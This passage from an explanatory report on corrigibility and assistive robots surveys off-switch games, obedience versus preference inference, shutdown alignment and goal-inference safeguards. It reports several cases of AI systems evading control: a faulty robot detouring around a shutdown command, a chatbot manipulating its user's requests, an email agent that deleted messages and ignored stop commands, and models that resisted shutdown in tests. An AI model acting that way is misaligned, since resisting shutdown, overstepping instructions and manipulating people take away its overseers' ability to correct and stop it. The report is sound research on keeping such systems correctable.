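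The faulty robot still treats the person's orders as evidence about θ, but no order can change its choice, because it values the risky action at either 2 or 54 and the alternative at 1. In 5% of cases the risky action causes a loss of 50, so the game is worth about −1 on average even if the person always gives the right order.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by carrying on. The person does better if the robot shuts down on command regardless of its calculations. They can then order the safe action and follow it with an order to shut down, which takes effect only if the robot has headed for the risky action anyway. The result is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

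This stops working if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the shutdown command applies. The faulty robot takes that route, and the average turns negative again. Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot also shuts down and does nothing useful. The second compensates the robot for the reward it would have earned by continuing. That works if the detour slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if the detour slightly raises it, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

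A reversed sign is a large error, so the example doesn't conflict with the linear bound on reward errors, which implies that small errors can have small effects under favourable conditions. The example is also less contrived than it may seem, because an assistant can end up with a reversed preference without a coding error, as the one with the faulty camera did when it concluded that a tea drinker preferred coffee. More evidence might still correct that assistant if it allowed for the camera's errors, but it wouldn't correct Carey's robot, whose model excludes the true reward function.

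A comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a more everyday example. If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking it for chocolate won't change its mind. It may decide that you have a bias against admitting what you really like. Alignment researchers call the general problem "fully updated deference". Once the AI has learned all it thinks it can about your preferences, it no longer has a reason to defer to you. That may be fine if it has learned them correctly.

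### When obedience beats inference

These inference errors may be a reason to have robots simply follow orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders as evidence of what the person wants and then does what it thinks is best for them.

They prove that if the second robot's model is right, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and eventually better if people sometimes give poor orders. It gains this advantage by disobeying. In the long run it follows an order only when that order is the best available. The worse a person's orders are, the more the robot can gain by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns from them.

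The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated people choosing among ten actions with ten features. When the model omitted some features people cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. An order that makes sense only because of a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues suggest erring towards a model with too many features.

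They also found that a wrong estimate of the person's reliability does less harm with maximum likelihood than with the inference method that is optimal when the model is right. The optimal method combines the orders with a prior, and a wrong estimate can change what the robot does. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and picks the preferences that best explain the orders, and the robot using it chose the same actions whatever reliability it assumed.

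Similarly, in the signal example, a robot that ignored its starting belief and picked whichever value of the action best explained the signal would obey a stop whenever it thought its error rate was below 50%. The robot whose designers told it 45% would now stop when it saw the command. If the 45% was correct, this policy would lose 0.5 per decision. That loss seems reasonable for a robot that obeys even when its estimate of its error rate is wrong.

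Milli and colleagues propose a test to help the robot detect when its model is wrong. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the model is sound, the action it leads to should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

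Carey gives a counterexample based on a perception error. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. It records both under one label, and whenever it chooses that label itself, it performs the bad action. The person picks the good action every time. The robot's predictions match its record perfectly, so it passes the test and then always performs the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the test but never shut down.

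The test compares the robot's predictions with the robot's own record, so it can catch a bad model of the person but not a fault in the record. To catch a faulty record, somebody has to check it against what the person did.

### What the person doesn't know

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues remove this assumption and find that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

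In the first example, a person wants to delete files on a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't. The robot has code that works on only one of the systems, and it knows which one. Old code earns 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code earns 5 on the new system but crashes the old one and loses 5. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

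If the robot always asks first, the person's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can raise that to 7/4 if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The robot loses very little by not asking about old code, since old code never does much harm. Its questions also become more useful, because the person now knows that any code the robot asks about is modern.

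A second example shows that a better-informed person can get less deference. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. The table gives the value of running the code.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the robot always to ask and for the person to agree only on 2.0, which is worth 1. If the person can see the whole number, always asking is worth 7/6, but the robot does better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which the person refuses on 1.0. This plan avoids the one disastrous combination and is worth 4/3. The robot therefore asks roughly half as often, even though the person has more information.

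Garber and colleagues also show that taking information away from the robot, or giving it a limited way to send messages, can make it defer less. If it can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best plans. The odd effects of extra information appear even when the person infers nothing from the fact that the robot has asked, so they don't depend on clever coordination.

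In these games, the person ends up better off when the robot defers less, because both sides know the rules and the robot has the payoffs right. But a robot that skipped the question because it had misread the code type would do so just as readily, and nobody would be in a position to object. In the second example, skipping the question gains only a sixth of a point over always asking. Whether that gain is worth having depends on how likely such a misreading is, which the model leaves out.

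### Conditions for stopping at the right time

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish the person's request, the robot's decision, and the shutdown, which the off-switch game treats as one event. A robot may receive a request and decide to obey but still fail to stop, for example because it has passed its work to other programs that keep running.

They call a robot "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever, on the information the person has, they would be better off with it off. They prove that a robot playing an assistance game meets this standard if four conditions hold:

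1. The robot can tell from its observations what the person values.
2. Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The robot knows everything the person has observed.

Perception errors can make a robot fail the first and last of these conditions. A robot that has misread someone's choices doesn't know what they value, and a car that hasn't seen the hazard doesn't know why its passenger is shouting. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a robot that fails one may still stop. But they are hard to meet, and a robot that met the first and last would hardly need to be told to stop.

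Shutdown alignment also allows some strange behaviour. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's requests and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down at the right times, as long as it has worked out what the user values. But it completely fails a user who simply wants it to obey.

"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" defines a strict standard called "shutdown instructability". The robot must shut down whenever the person requests it, make sure the person is in a position to request shutdown when necessary, and never make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do harm. A robot that misses one stop command in a hundred fails the first requirement, however good its intentions.

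None of the earlier methods the paper examines, including assistance games, guarantees this without strong assumptions. The paper offers a method that does, but the robot has to know what the person values to judge when a request is necessary. The paper acknowledges that a robot with that knowledge would have much less need of instructions.

### Correcting a robot with a single move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) presents the most hopeful recent result. Its robot infers more from the person's actions than it would under the usual methods, which makes the robot easier to correct.

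In the example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants shape 1, so they place their block at the side. A robot that treats this as an ordinary building move reasons that someone who wanted shape 2 would also have done it half the time. If b is its starting belief in shape 1, its new belief is at most

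2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this stays below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and builds shape 2. The person could have placed their own block on top, but that would also have led to shape 2, so no move will get them the shape they want. The belief stays below this ceiling even if the robot assumes people are perfectly rational.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person is thinking about how it will react. Someone who wants shape 2 could place either block first. Placing the top block rules out shape 1 and makes the robot certain, while placing the side block leaves it slightly less sure and more likely to make a mistake. A person who thinks this through will place the top block first. So if the side block comes first, the robot concludes that the person wants shape 1, and its belief in shape 1 rises to 100% from any starting point above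 zero.

This answers the recurring problem of a robot so confident in the wrong goal that it ignores the person. The person needs no special stop signal, because they correct the robot through the work itself. They also lose nothing by doing so, since both first moves for shape 2 were equally good. For games of this type, the researchers prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint plan, and that computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

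They also reply to critics who say that such a robot relies too heavily on people meaning to communicate. They argue that, whatever the person intends, the robot responds more to what the person does, so the person has more control over the outcome. This is a strong point, because someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to start at the top next time, while no move they could learn would work with the other robot.

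But people have to learn the convention first. Suppose 10% of people want shape 1, and those who want shape 2 start with either block at random. The ordinary robot builds shape 2 every time and is right for 90% of people. The new robot gets shape 1 right every time but misreads half the people who want shape 2, so it is right for 55%. Once everyone knows the convention, the new robot is right for everyone.

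The proof also assumes that the robot sees the person's move correctly. If the robot misreads 10% of moves and knows it, a side block raises its belief in shape 1 from 10% to only 50%, even if everyone follows the convention. If it doesn't know that it misreads moves, a single misread block makes it certain of the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation on the block example, with no human participants, so nobody yet knows how quickly people would pick up the convention or how often a camera would misread their moves.

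### A switch or a request?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to check with her before acting. It began deleting her messages. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she stopped it at the computer running it, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

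According to Yue, the agent lost her original instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space, which is a failure of memory. It is less clear why the agent ignored the later stop commands. It may not have processed them in time, or it may have processed them but prioritized the task. Ending the program stopped the agent without anyone needing to know the reason.

The main argument for a physical switch is that it doesn't depend on the robot's camera, its model of the person or its belief about what they want, so an error in any of these doesn't stop the switch from working. In the signal example, a working switch makes e zero, so the robot's estimate of e no longer matters.

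A request has some advantages over an off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a machine should treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is more likely to end badly, and that a machine that cares about people's preferences has a further reason to comply. A request can also include details that are hard to express with one button, such as "Stop reaching, but don't drop the cup."

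Thorstad cites tests in which 13 AI models worked through maths problems and learned partway that the next step would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. These are 2025 models, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern suggests that some apparent disobedience was confusion about an unclear request.

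Clearer wording helps a system that receives the words correctly and gives them weight, but it would not help Carey's robot with the sign error or a robot that records a raised palm as a wave.

Carey and Everitt point out that shutting a system down could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work to other agents. Cutting the power to a prosthetic knee in the middle of a step could make its wearer fall. A stop switch should therefore put the machine into a safe state, which may mean holding still for an arm but not for a wheelchair in the road. A switch also works for anyone who presses it, as the toddler example shows.

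Carey favours a compromise in which a small, separate software module watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The module should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it or work around it. This seems the right aim for most of the assistants in this report. But the module can stay small only if the command is easy to recognise, like a button press or a pull on a cord. If it has to recognise a hand gesture or a pattern of brain activity, it needs the same kind of perception software whose mistakes it is supposed to guard against.

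People who can press a button should have a stop button, even if the assistant normally responds to gestures or gaze. For people who can move only their eyes, designers could reserve one distinctive signal for "stop", such as closing both eyes for two seconds, and have the arm obey it every time, regardless of its estimate of what the person wants. The arm would sometimes stop when the person was only resting their eyes, and they would have to restart it.

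## Robots that show their guess or act without one

People can correct a robot arm in time only if they notice that it has misread them. When two cups stand side by side, the paths to them look almost the same, so a person may not notice the mistake until the arm is about to grasp the wrong cup. Some designers assume misreadings will happen and try to limit the damage. Their robots may show people which goal they have inferred, help less when the inference is uncertain, or help without inferring a goal at all.

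### Moving so that people can see the guess

Engineers call a robot's motion legible if an onlooker can quickly tell where the robot is heading. They first used legible motion to reveal a robot's own goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to reveal what a robot arm has inferred about its user's goal.

Their arm infers the goal from joystick commands, using Bayes' rule and the noisy-rationality model. It then scores each movement it could make next:

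legibility of a = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | closest rival)

P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g would make movement a, and the closest rival is the other goal that best fits the movement. The score depends mainly on how much closer the movement brings the arm to each object. A movement that brings the arm one centimetre closer to both cups scores about zero. If the arm instead gets 0.9 centimetres closer to the left cup and only 0.5 closer to the right, it makes slower progress but shows more clearly that it is going left.

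The arm chooses the movement with the highest value of

λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal

where λ sets how much clarity matters. If λ is zero, the arm goes straight to the object. If λ is larger, the arm swings out to one side first, away from the other object.

In a computer simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through, the software paused and asked them which target the robot had inferred. When the robot took the direct path, they answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials, barely better than chance. With λ at 5 they were right in 96, and with λ at 10 in 99. They also pushed the joystick less, presumably because they could see that the robot had inferred their target. Some found the highest setting too assertive, and the participants' average rating of their collaboration with the robot was about the same at both settings.

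Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the arm was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Its less direct path added about a second to a ten-second movement.

This is good evidence that legible motion saves effort when the robot is right, but much weaker evidence about what happens when it is wrong. In the simulation's legible trials, people nearly always said the robot had understood them, so it must rarely have guessed wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident errors, and warn that their method could make a wrong belief "more salient and harder for the user to ignore".

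It would be harder to ignore because of how the arm shares control. The user normally has 60% of the control, but this falls to 20% when the arm is certain of the goal and close to it. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm takes over completely, however unsure it is. That suits someone who has seen the arm heading the right way and wants to rest their hand. But if someone lets go in alarm, or their hand slips off, the arm keeps moving under its own control instead of stopping.

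Legible motion also depends on the user watching the arm. *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* (2026) warns of "silent failures", in which an assistant acts on wrong information without showing any doubt and a disabled user has no easy way to check. A blind person could not see the curve of the arm's path and would need a signal they could hear or feel.

### A headset, a wristband and a touch

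In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) gave users feedback they could see and feel. An augmented-reality headset drew the robot arm's possible paths over the user's view of the room. Paths to likely goals were orange, while paths to unlikely ones faded until they disappeared. The user could therefore see which alternatives remained, which a single movement can't show.

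A wristband asked for help by squeezing the user's wrist and vibrating. If it vibrated at the top and bottom, for example, the user should steer up or down. The software decided when to ask by calculating

C = Σ P(g) × (value of the best move for g − value of the robot's planned move)

over all the possible goals. If the arm is still far from two shelves, the same move suits both and C is small. As the paths separate, C grows, and once it passes a threshold the wristband prompts the user.

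Ten people tried this while playing a computer game on a screen that they couldn't watch at the same time as the robot. The headset alone did not reduce the time they spent steering, compared with a display on the game's screen. The wristband let them score higher in the game. Using both together reduced steering time and made their corrections more informative. Several participants found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that the wristband might work about as well with an ordinary screen.

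The wristband responds to the robot's uncertainty, so it is unlikely to signal a confident mistake. When two goals lie in similar directions, C is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the belief in one of them. In the two-cup example, the stuck eye tracker produced a 98.5% belief in the wrong goal. That would reduce C to about 6% of its value at 50%, so the wristband would probably stay still. The headset would show the wrong goal in bright orange, but the person would have to be looking to notice it.

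A robot can also treat its guess about a person's intention as provisional and keep checking it. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied people assembling wire connectors with a robot arm. The person lined up the parts and the arm pushed them together. If a push failed, the person could take hold of the arm and guide it. The arm normally avoided the person's hand, so it had to work out whether the person was reaching for the arm or past it.

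Cameras tracked the person's right wrist. If the software estimated a probability above 90% for half a second that the person wanted to guide the arm, the arm moved towards their hand. If, during the approach, it estimated a probability above 80% for a full second that the hand was heading for one of the work areas, the arm went back to work. The person could guide the arm only after pushing it with a force of more than 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag.

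Ten people worked with and without the checking step. In trials where the robot misread at least one reach, they used an average of 9.3 joules moving the arm with the check and 20.5 without it. These averages are uncertain, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference. People rated the robot significantly better at recognising when they wanted to cooperate with the check, at 4.7 out of 5 compared with 3.7 without it.

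The check works well against a guess made too early, because a hand that was only passing soon moves on. It does little against a faulty wrist tracker, since the original guess and the check both rely on it. Touch is a better safeguard because it uses a separate sensor and, like the key that Casper's users press, requires a deliberate act. But by the time touch can confirm the guess, the arm has already moved towards the person. One participant felt unsafe because the robot was trying both to avoid them and to cooperate with them.

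### Sharing control according to doubt

A robot can do less when it is unsure, instead of asking for help. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) measure doubt by the entropy of the belief, as the adaptive software for a prosthetic leg did. They divide the entropy by its highest possible value to get Ĥ, which runs from 0 when one goal has all the probability to 1 when all the goals are equally likely. Here entropy continuously sets how much control the user has, whereas the leg's software and the sip-and-puff assistant used it only as a cut-off.

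The controller plans ten small steps ahead and looks for movements that keep the following cost low (this leaves out the term for rotating the hand):

Ĥ × (distance from where the user is steering)² + (1 − Ĥ) × Σ P(g) × (distance from g)²

If speed limits and obstacles don't interfere, the result is a weighted average of the user's chosen position, with weight Ĥ, and the average position of the likely goals, with weight 1 − Ĥ.

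If there are six objects and all are equally likely, the user has full control. If one has a probability of 90% and the others have 2% each, Ĥ is 0.27, so the software has 73% of the control. If two objects have 50% each, the software still has 61%, although it can't tell which of them the user wants, and it pulls the arm towards a point between them. That may help if the objects are next to each other, but not if they are at opposite ends of the table. Jain and Argall's arm would give no help with such a tie, because it compares only the two most likely goals.

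Twenty people steered the robot arm with a game controller to take three objects out of a container in a set order. They watched the arm on a monitor fitted with an eye tracker. The software inferred each target from their gaze and steering, and took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence.

With the new controller, people retrieved each object in 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for a method that helped only once the arm was near a target specified in advance and 24.7 seconds for one that adjusted its help according to the distance to every object. They also used at least 60% less joystick input than with either of the other methods.

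It is unclear how much of the gain came from entropy. Neither of the older methods used gaze, so the new controller may have done better mainly because it guessed the target sooner. Genua and colleagues did not compare it with a system that made the same guesses but shared control by another rule, and they left a test without gaze for future work. Participants also rated the 11.2-second method about as highly as the new controller for control, predictability and understanding of their intentions.

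Entropy measures the software's confidence in its guess, and a constant sensor error can produce high confidence in the wrong goal. In the example with two cups, three readings from the stuck tracker give an Ĥ of 0.11, so the software would take 89% of the control. After ten readings, the user's share would be almost zero. Fu and colleagues' arm never takes more than 10% of the control, but this controller is designed to reach full autonomy.

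The software multiplies the evidence from gaze and steering, so the joystick could still change the belief, but only if its evidence outweighs the evidence from the stuck tracker. If each gaze reading multiplies the odds in favour of cup A by 4, and each push towards cup B divides them by 3, the odds rise by a third at every step, and the software would keep favouring cup A however long the user pushed.

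The controller's gaze filter removes only quick eye movements and keeps steady looks that last at least a tenth of a second. A badly calibrated tracker can record a steady look at one object as an equally steady look at its neighbour, which would pass the filter. In a container of closely packed objects, a small calibration error would be enough to cause this. The study did not test the controller with a miscalibrated tracker.

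A sensible precaution would be to calculate one belief about the user's goal from gaze and another from the joystick, and return control to the user if the two strongly disagree. Multiplying the evidence together hides such a conflict. The precaution would sometimes slow the arm down when gaze was right, but it would let someone with a faulty eye tracker regain control. It would not help someone who can steer only with their eyes.

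### Helping without a goal

A robot that never infers a goal can't infer the wrong one. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", propose that the robot should instead increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings. The standard measure of this ability is empowerment:

E(s) = max I(A ; S | s)

A is the person's next series of actions, s is the situation they start in, and S is the situation they end up in. I is mutual information, which is how much you learn about the outcome by knowing the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose what to do. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach. Someone who can get to any of four rooms has two bits of empowerment, but only one bit if two of the rooms are locked.

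Du and colleagues describe a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. The robot can therefore give the person every real choice by opening only B and C, without knowing which one they want.

They tested the idea on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. The person couldn't move the blocks, but a robot helper could. The table compares empowerment with several versions of goal inference. The last column leaves out failed trials.

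| How the robot decided what to do | Success, person trapped in a corner | Success, person trapped in the centre | Average steps to the goal from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred a goal from two, including the right one | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred a goal from two, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred a goal from every square | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

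When the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference was the better method because it was faster. Its failures happened when the robot put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, and the robot learned nothing new from this, so neither of them moved again. The robot that used empowerment did not get stuck this way, because freeing a blocked square gives the person another place to go.

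Du and colleagues also tested a simplified measure of empowerment, or how much control a person has, with 20 people who played Lunar Lander with help from an AI copilot. The copilot couldn't see the landing site. It estimated the player's control by simulating ten random flights from the current position and measuring how far apart they ended. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment bonus. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the spacecraft, which made it easier to steer.

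The copilot's training also rewarded successful landings, so this result did not come from empowerment alone. If the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Hovering scores higher on empowerment because the spacecraft can still go anywhere, which it can't do after landing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses a version called effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions affect later events given how they actually behave, rather than the most influence they could have. The software learns this from experience and can handle more complicated settings. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91 points, while an assistant that inferred the person's rewards scored 39. But an assistant that acted at random scored 69, so the reward-inferring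 assistant was a weak baseline.

These tests used simulated people. Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a noisily rational person, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward on average. They assume that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations, but real people want some things far more often than others.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to programming. They trained a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted less of the code they had accepted.

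Maximising someone's options doesn't always help them. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them having the child. Giving the user more options can also reduce somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to grids with movable boxes and trained the assistant to empower only the user. Depending on the set-up, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids. On the same grids, the rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective, so a better objective might reduce the harm.

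*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different measure of a person's power, based on how wide a range of goals they could achieve. As with the earlier methods, the assistant doesn't need to know the person's current goal.

### What the assistant still has to perceive

A robot using these methods doesn't guess what a person wants, but it still needs to know where the person is and what they can do. In the example with four doors, the robot must know that door A is too small. If it overestimates the abilities of someone in a wheelchair, it may clear a path that ends in a flight of steps and count this as an improvement.

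Effective empowerment also requires a record of the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge could be hard to obtain. Errors in that record can make the person seem to have less control than they do. Suppose a person turns left half the time and right half the time, and each turn leads to a different room. Their action fully determines where they end up, so the mutual information between action and room is one bit. If a camera randomly swaps left and right in 10% of its records, the measured value falls to 0.53 bits.

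If the camera is stuck and records "left" every time, the measured value is zero whatever the assistant does, so the assistant can't learn which of its actions help. A camera that always swaps left and right does no harm here, because its record still predicts the room perfectly and the value stays at one bit. The same fault would send a robot that infers goals to the wrong cup every time.

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant hardly faces this problem, since a text editor records exactly what the programmer types. Their results therefore tell us more about how much people like this kind of help than about how well it would work from a robot that watches a kitchen through a camera. The robot could also mistake a visitor for its user. It would then increase the visitor's options, possibly at the user's expense, without inferring a goal for either of them.

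### People who overcame the wrong help

The designs so far try to make the robot's behaviour safer, but people also adapt, and can sometimes get what they want from a robot that is pulling the wrong way. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to use it to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The software's three possible goals were all empty spots around the cups, so its "assistance" pulled the arm away from both of them.

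Thirty people made four attempts each. The researchers then made the task easier for those who had succeeded at most once, and harder for those who had succeeded at least three times.

| Attempts | People | User's share of control | Speed of the arm | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 30 | 50% | Normal | 42 of 120 |
| Last four, easier | 16 | 80% | Half | 61 of 64 |
| Last four, unchanged | 9 | 50% | Normal | 16 of 36 |
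| Last four, harder | 5 | 20% | One and a half times | 10 of 20 |

Everyone succeeded at least once. People did slightly better in the later attempts of each set, which suggests they were learning how to handle the assistance. Some tried a few movements first to see how the arm responded. Others looked for a place above the cup where the arm would stay fairly still, then lowered it from there with small corrections.

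It is surprising that the five people with only 20% of the control succeeded. If the assistance pulls at full strength and the user pushes straight against it, the arm should still move the wrong way at 60% of its top speed. They probably succeeded because their pushes also affected which goal the software inferred, and so changed the direction of the pull. In Aronson and Admoni's study of gaze, people whose assistant didn't use joystick input to guess the goal found a wrong guess nearly impossible to correct. A person's ability to overcome a mistake may depend as much on whether the software uses their corrections to update its guess as on their share of control.

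People's adaptation to assistance also makes their goals harder to infer. In another experiment by Aronson and Short, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles on a screen. When their key presses affected only the software's guess about which bubble they wanted, ten of them described pressing keys more or less at random. The software treated those presses as evidence of a goal, because its behaviour model was built on the assumption that people would act the same way with assistance as without it.

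These studies don't show that people with severe impairments could overcome wrong help in the same way. Of the 30 people who used the arm, 26 were students, and many had watched others try it first. Participants used a joystick that allowed small adjustments in any direction, whereas a sip-and-puff user may have to switch modes before correcting a sideways pull. Tiredness would make repeated corrections harder, and trying out movements to understand the arm, as participants did, would take such a user much more time and effort.

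*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly more direct evidence. It describes a feeding robot that decides when to offer the next bite by using sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements. Seventeen people tried it, two of whom had motor impairments. One of those two felt "in control of the meal" because the robot stopped when they wanted it to. But a participant without impairments said it sometimes failed to notice that they were still chewing, and Gupta and colleagues report that people had to watch the robot more closely when this happened. Someone who can't turn their head away from a bite that comes too early may have no quick way to correct the robot.

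Leaving the user with most of the control is therefore a weaker safeguard for people with severe impairments, who most need the robot to do the work. Slowing the arm down could help them more, because it gives them time to notice a mistake and respond without pushing harder. In Aronson and Short's study, the people who had struggled most succeeded in 95% of their attempts when the arm moved at half speed and they had 80% of the control. The researchers changed both settings together, so nobody yet knows how much the lower speed would help by itself.
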